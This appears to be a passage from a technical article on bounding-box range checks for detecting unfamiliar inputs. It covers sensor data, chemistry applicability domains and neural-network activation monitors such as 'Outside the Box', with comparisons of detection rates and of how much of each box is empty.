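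Trimming barely reduces the empty share of the box, because it cuts off only the ends of each range and most unfamiliar combinations consist of ordinary values. For the five redundant sensors with errors of up to 0.05, trimming to the 1st and 99th percentiles shortens each range from 1.10 to 1.01. The occupied fraction rises from 0.032% to 0.044%, but false alarms rise from at most 0.1% to 5.7%, and the sensor stuck at 0.2 still passes.

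With normally distributed features, trimming shrinks the box much more. The range of 10,000 samples reaches about 3.85 standard deviations either side of the mean, and the trimmed range reaches 2.33, so a box over ten features keeps 0.6% of its volume. But the ellipsoid that fits inside the box shrinks by the same factor, so the ellipsoid formula gives the same occupied fraction as before.

The documentation warns that the three-standard-deviation option assumes normal features. With 100 independent normal features, it would reject 24% of familiar inputs. With uniform features, the check is too loose, because three standard deviations reach 1.73 times as far from the mean as the data do. For ten such features, it accepts a region 243 times the volume of the box that contains the data.

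The scikit-fingerprints library also offers a rotated box, *PCABoundingBoxADChecker*, which sets its limits along the data's principal axes and lets the user keep only some of them. Dropping the axes along which the data hardly vary can remove the most useful part of the test, because those axes reveal a broken constraint. In the five-sensor example, the first axis accounts for 99.2% of the variance, so a user who asks for enough axes to explain 99% keeps only that one. The check then tests only the sum of the five readings, and the set with the stuck sensor passes.

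### Looking for empty boxes in the training data

Engineers can also use boxes to find gaps in a dataset before training a model on it. A simple search starts from a random point inside the data's bounding box and pushes the sides of a small box outwards until each one meets a sample or the edge of the bounding box. Repeating this from many starting points and keeping the largest box usually finds a big gap, because a random point is more likely to land in a big gap than in a small one.

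The Iris data, a standard teaching set of 150 flowers with four measurements each, contain such gaps. No flower in the set has a petal longer than 1.9 cm and narrower than 1 cm, a region that takes up 32% of the bounding box. There are also no flowers with petals shorter than 3 cm and wider than 0.6 cm, and the two regions together cover more than half the box. A botanist can read both rules and judge whether such flowers exist.

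The search becomes less informative as the number of features grows. A cube that would hold ten of 10,000 evenly spread samples covers 10% of each feature's range with three features and 65% with sixteen, so "nearby" samples can differ by most of the range. The search fails in a different way on a standard set of pen-written digits. Each digit consists of eight pen positions, or 16 numbers, scaled so that at least one horizontal coordinate is 0 and another is 100. Every digit therefore lies on the surface of the bounding box, and the search returns the whole interior as one empty box. This result is correct but doesn't help anyone who wants to know which digits are missing. The search also ignores connections between features, so it suits measurements of a flower better than neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

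### Outside the Box

Monitors for neural networks apply the range check to the activations of neurons. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, wanted to catch images from classes that a network had never seen, because a classifier has to assign every image to one of the classes it knows. They build the monitor as follows:

1. Choose one or more layers near the network's output, where images of the same class tend to produce similar activations.
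2. Run the training images through the network and collect the activations for each class, leaving out the images that the network misclassifies.
3. Split each class into clusters, adding clusters until another one improves the fit by less than a set threshold.
4. Fit a bounding box around each cluster.
5. If false alarms matter more than missed novelties, widen every box by a fixed percentage.

When a new image arrives, the network predicts a class, and the monitor checks the activations against only that class's boxes. If the network labels the image a 3, the activations have to fall in one of the boxes for 3s. A monitor that covers several layers accepts the image only if it passes at every layer.

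Henzinger and colleagues tested the box monitor on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They trained each network on some of the classes and tested it on all of them. They also tested a method that rejected an image when the network's highest class probability was below 0.9 or 0.99. It did poorly when the network had been trained on few classes, because networks tend to assign high probabilities to novel images too. Another method stored which combinations of neurons were switched on, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. The box monitor took less than a millisecond per image.

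In one experiment, they also fitted the boxes to the test images of the known classes. This removed the false alarms, as it had to, because a box never rejects a point used to set its limits. It also often barely affected detection, which suggests that more data from the known classes would reduce false alarms without hiding many novelties.

Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, and most of the additional warnings were correct. For the digits, monitoring only the last of the three hidden layers compared was enough when the network was trained on many classes, but combining layers worked better than any single layer when it was trained on few.

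The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the ranges to settle, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and widened the boxes by 10%. For the digits with five known classes, widening by 9% was enough to eliminate false alarms. The widening applies to every side of a box, so 9% multiplies the volume by 31 in a layer of 40 neurons, and 10% multiplies it by 3,000 in a layer of 84 neurons.

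They also tried balls and octagons. Balls were too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction and neurons differ in their ranges. Octagons add limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, much like the pairwise limits that worked well for redundant sensors. Octagons detected more novelties than boxes in the same layer but also raised more false alarms. As with the sensors, the extra limits weaken the false-alarm guarantee. For 40 neurons and a cluster of 6,000 images, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 1.3% for the box and 53% for the octagon. Boxes in four layers detected more novelties than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121, but the comparison favours the boxes because they monitored three more layers.

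### Why a mostly empty box still catches novel inputs

A box over 40 neurons can detect novel images even though it is almost entirely empty. The empty fraction is calculated for points scattered evenly through the box, and novel images are not scattered that way. Many fall outside the box altogether, because one out-of-range feature is enough and there may be hundreds of features.

Suppose each feature of a novel input has a 1% chance of falling outside its training range. For a normally distributed feature and 50,000 training samples, this happens if novel inputs spread about two-thirds more widely than familiar ones. A familiar input leaves each range with a chance of only 0.004%. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one leaves its range is

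1 − (1 − p)^d,

where p is the chance for one feature and d is the number of features.

| Independent features | Novel inputs rejected, p = 1% | Familiar inputs rejected, p = 0.004% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 40 | 33% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 99% | 2% |

Dependence between features weakens this effect and also leaves more of the box empty. If the 500 features consist of ten groups of 50 identical copies, a novel input has only ten separate chances to fall outside a range, and the check rejects 10% of novel inputs instead of 99%. A box monitor therefore works well when novel inputs have extreme values in several unrelated features, but if only the combination of values is novel, it rejects them no more often than familiar inputs.

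Cheng and colleagues tested how a digit classifier behaves in the empty parts of the boxes used to monitor 40 of its neurons. A box over 40 neurons has about a trillion corners, nearly all of them without a training image. The researchers drew ten random points from each of 1,000 unoccupied corners and fed them to the remaining layers. For many of these points, the network gave one digit a high probability. They then retrained the network to give every digit a probability of about a tenth at such points, changing only the layers after the monitored one so that the boxes stayed valid. Accuracy on the test images barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.84%. Because the researchers sampled activations directly, the experiment shows that the network is overconfident in the corners but not how often real images end up there.

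### Later monitors

Later work mostly keeps the boxes but changes how the monitor uses them. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that tolerates a set number of out-of-range neurons, much as the chemistry software allows some violations. *Into the Unknown* (2020) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance to the predicted class, so a human reviewer can see how strong each warning is. The reviewer labels the new classes and the monitor adapts to them, which improved accuracy over time when novel classes appeared often.

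Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also build boxes around the activations of images the network got wrong. An input that falls only in the boxes for correct decisions passes, and one that falls in both kinds gets the verdict "uncertain". If the two kinds of box still overlap after the engineer makes them smaller, the network itself doesn't separate its correct decisions from its mistakes.

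A yes-or-no check becomes unworkable when there are many features and few images per box. Yahiaoui and colleagues use roughly as many clusters per class as the square root of the number of images. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, that means about 70 boxes per class, each built from about 70 images. The last layer before the output has 512 activations, and a new ordinary image has roughly a 2/71 chance of falling outside its box's range on each one. It therefore violates about 14 limits on average, so a strict check would probably reject most ordinary images.

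Their detector therefore counts the violations and compares the image with the box it violates least. Another version sums how far the values fall outside the limits. A further refinement averages the scores over all classes, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities, which helps when the network does not clearly favor one of several similar classes.

The tests used standard image benchmarks. "Far" images look very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. "Near" images are similar photographs of other things. The table gives results for the averaged violation count. The ranking score is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

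| Training images | Far: ranking score | Far: false alarms when catching 95% | Near: ranking score | Near: false alarms when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 20% | 90.7% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.7% | 42% | 80.0% | 58% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 94.8% | 23% | 83.6% | 58% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 95.1% | 22% | 78.6% | 66% |

The version that sums distances had a higher ranking score than every Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detector in the comparison on all eight tests, though it led by only about 0.1 percentage points on the near images for the two CIFAR sets. These results are good by the field's standards, but an operator who wants to catch 95% of unfamiliar images would still get a false alarm on at least one familiar image in five.

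Adding features helps mainly with images that look very different from the training images. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added measurements from two earlier layers to those from the last layer, the ranking score on CIFAR-100 rose from 83.5% to 88.0% for these far images but fell from 79.6% to 77.5% for near ones. Near images share colours, edges and textures with the training images, so the extra features rarely leave their ranges and mostly add noise.

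Long, thin clusters leave the boxes nearly as large as before, and adding more of them hardly changed the score. Compact clusters improved the score on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, adding clusters slightly lowered the score for near images, probably because the extremes of a small cluster depend too much on chance.

### Measuring the empty space directly

Evaluations of the monitors above mostly measure detection performance rather than how empty the boxes are. Wu and colleagues propose a measure of emptiness to help engineers choose the number of clusters. They divide the overall box into equal cells and calculate the share of cells that the cluster boxes touch. In their example, five points in two features form two clusters, whose boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%. The two boxes cover 12.5% of the overall area, so the coarse cells make the overall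 box look fuller than it is. With many neurons, there are too many cells to count, so they calculate upper and lower limits on the share from the sizes of the boxes and their pairwise overlaps.

Measurements are cleaner in computer graphics, because the true shape is known. Programs that draw scenes put a simple shape around each complicated object and skip the slow test for any point outside it. A point inside the simple shape that misses the object is a false positive and wastes computing time. Liu, Fischer and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens with several simple shapes in *Neural Bounding*. They used nine images in two dimensions, nine solid objects such as a teapot in three, and three rotating objects in four, with time as the fourth dimension. The next table shows their false-positive rates for single points.

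| Shape | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box along the axes | 28.4% | 28.5% | 81.7% |
| Rotated box | 27.0% | 26.1% | 76.2% |
| Hierarchy of boxes | 10.4% | 10.0% | 39.8% |
| Neural network | 3.2% | 4.2% | 10.9% |

The paper describes the rate as the share of positives that are wrong, which is the empty fraction of the box. But its formula for computing time treats the rate as a share of all queries. If the reported figures are shares of all queries, the box is emptier than they suggest.

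The box does no worse in three dimensions than in two, so adding a dimension doesn't by itself make a box emptier. The jump at four dimensions comes with a new dependence, because the positions of a rotating object's parts depend on time and a single box has to contain every orientation. The size of the jump is uncertain because it is based on only three rotating objects. When the query is a whole plane instead of a point, the box's rate falls from 21.3% in two dimensions to 3.6% in four.

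Liu and colleagues' neural network fits the objects far more closely than any box, and in their tests it missed fewer than one in 100 million of the points that belonged to an object. They trained it on points sampled both inside and outside each object, and penalized missed points more heavily as training went on. An engineer who monitors a sensor system or a classifier usually has only the inside points, because labeling the empty part of the box requires knowing which combinations of features the system could produce.
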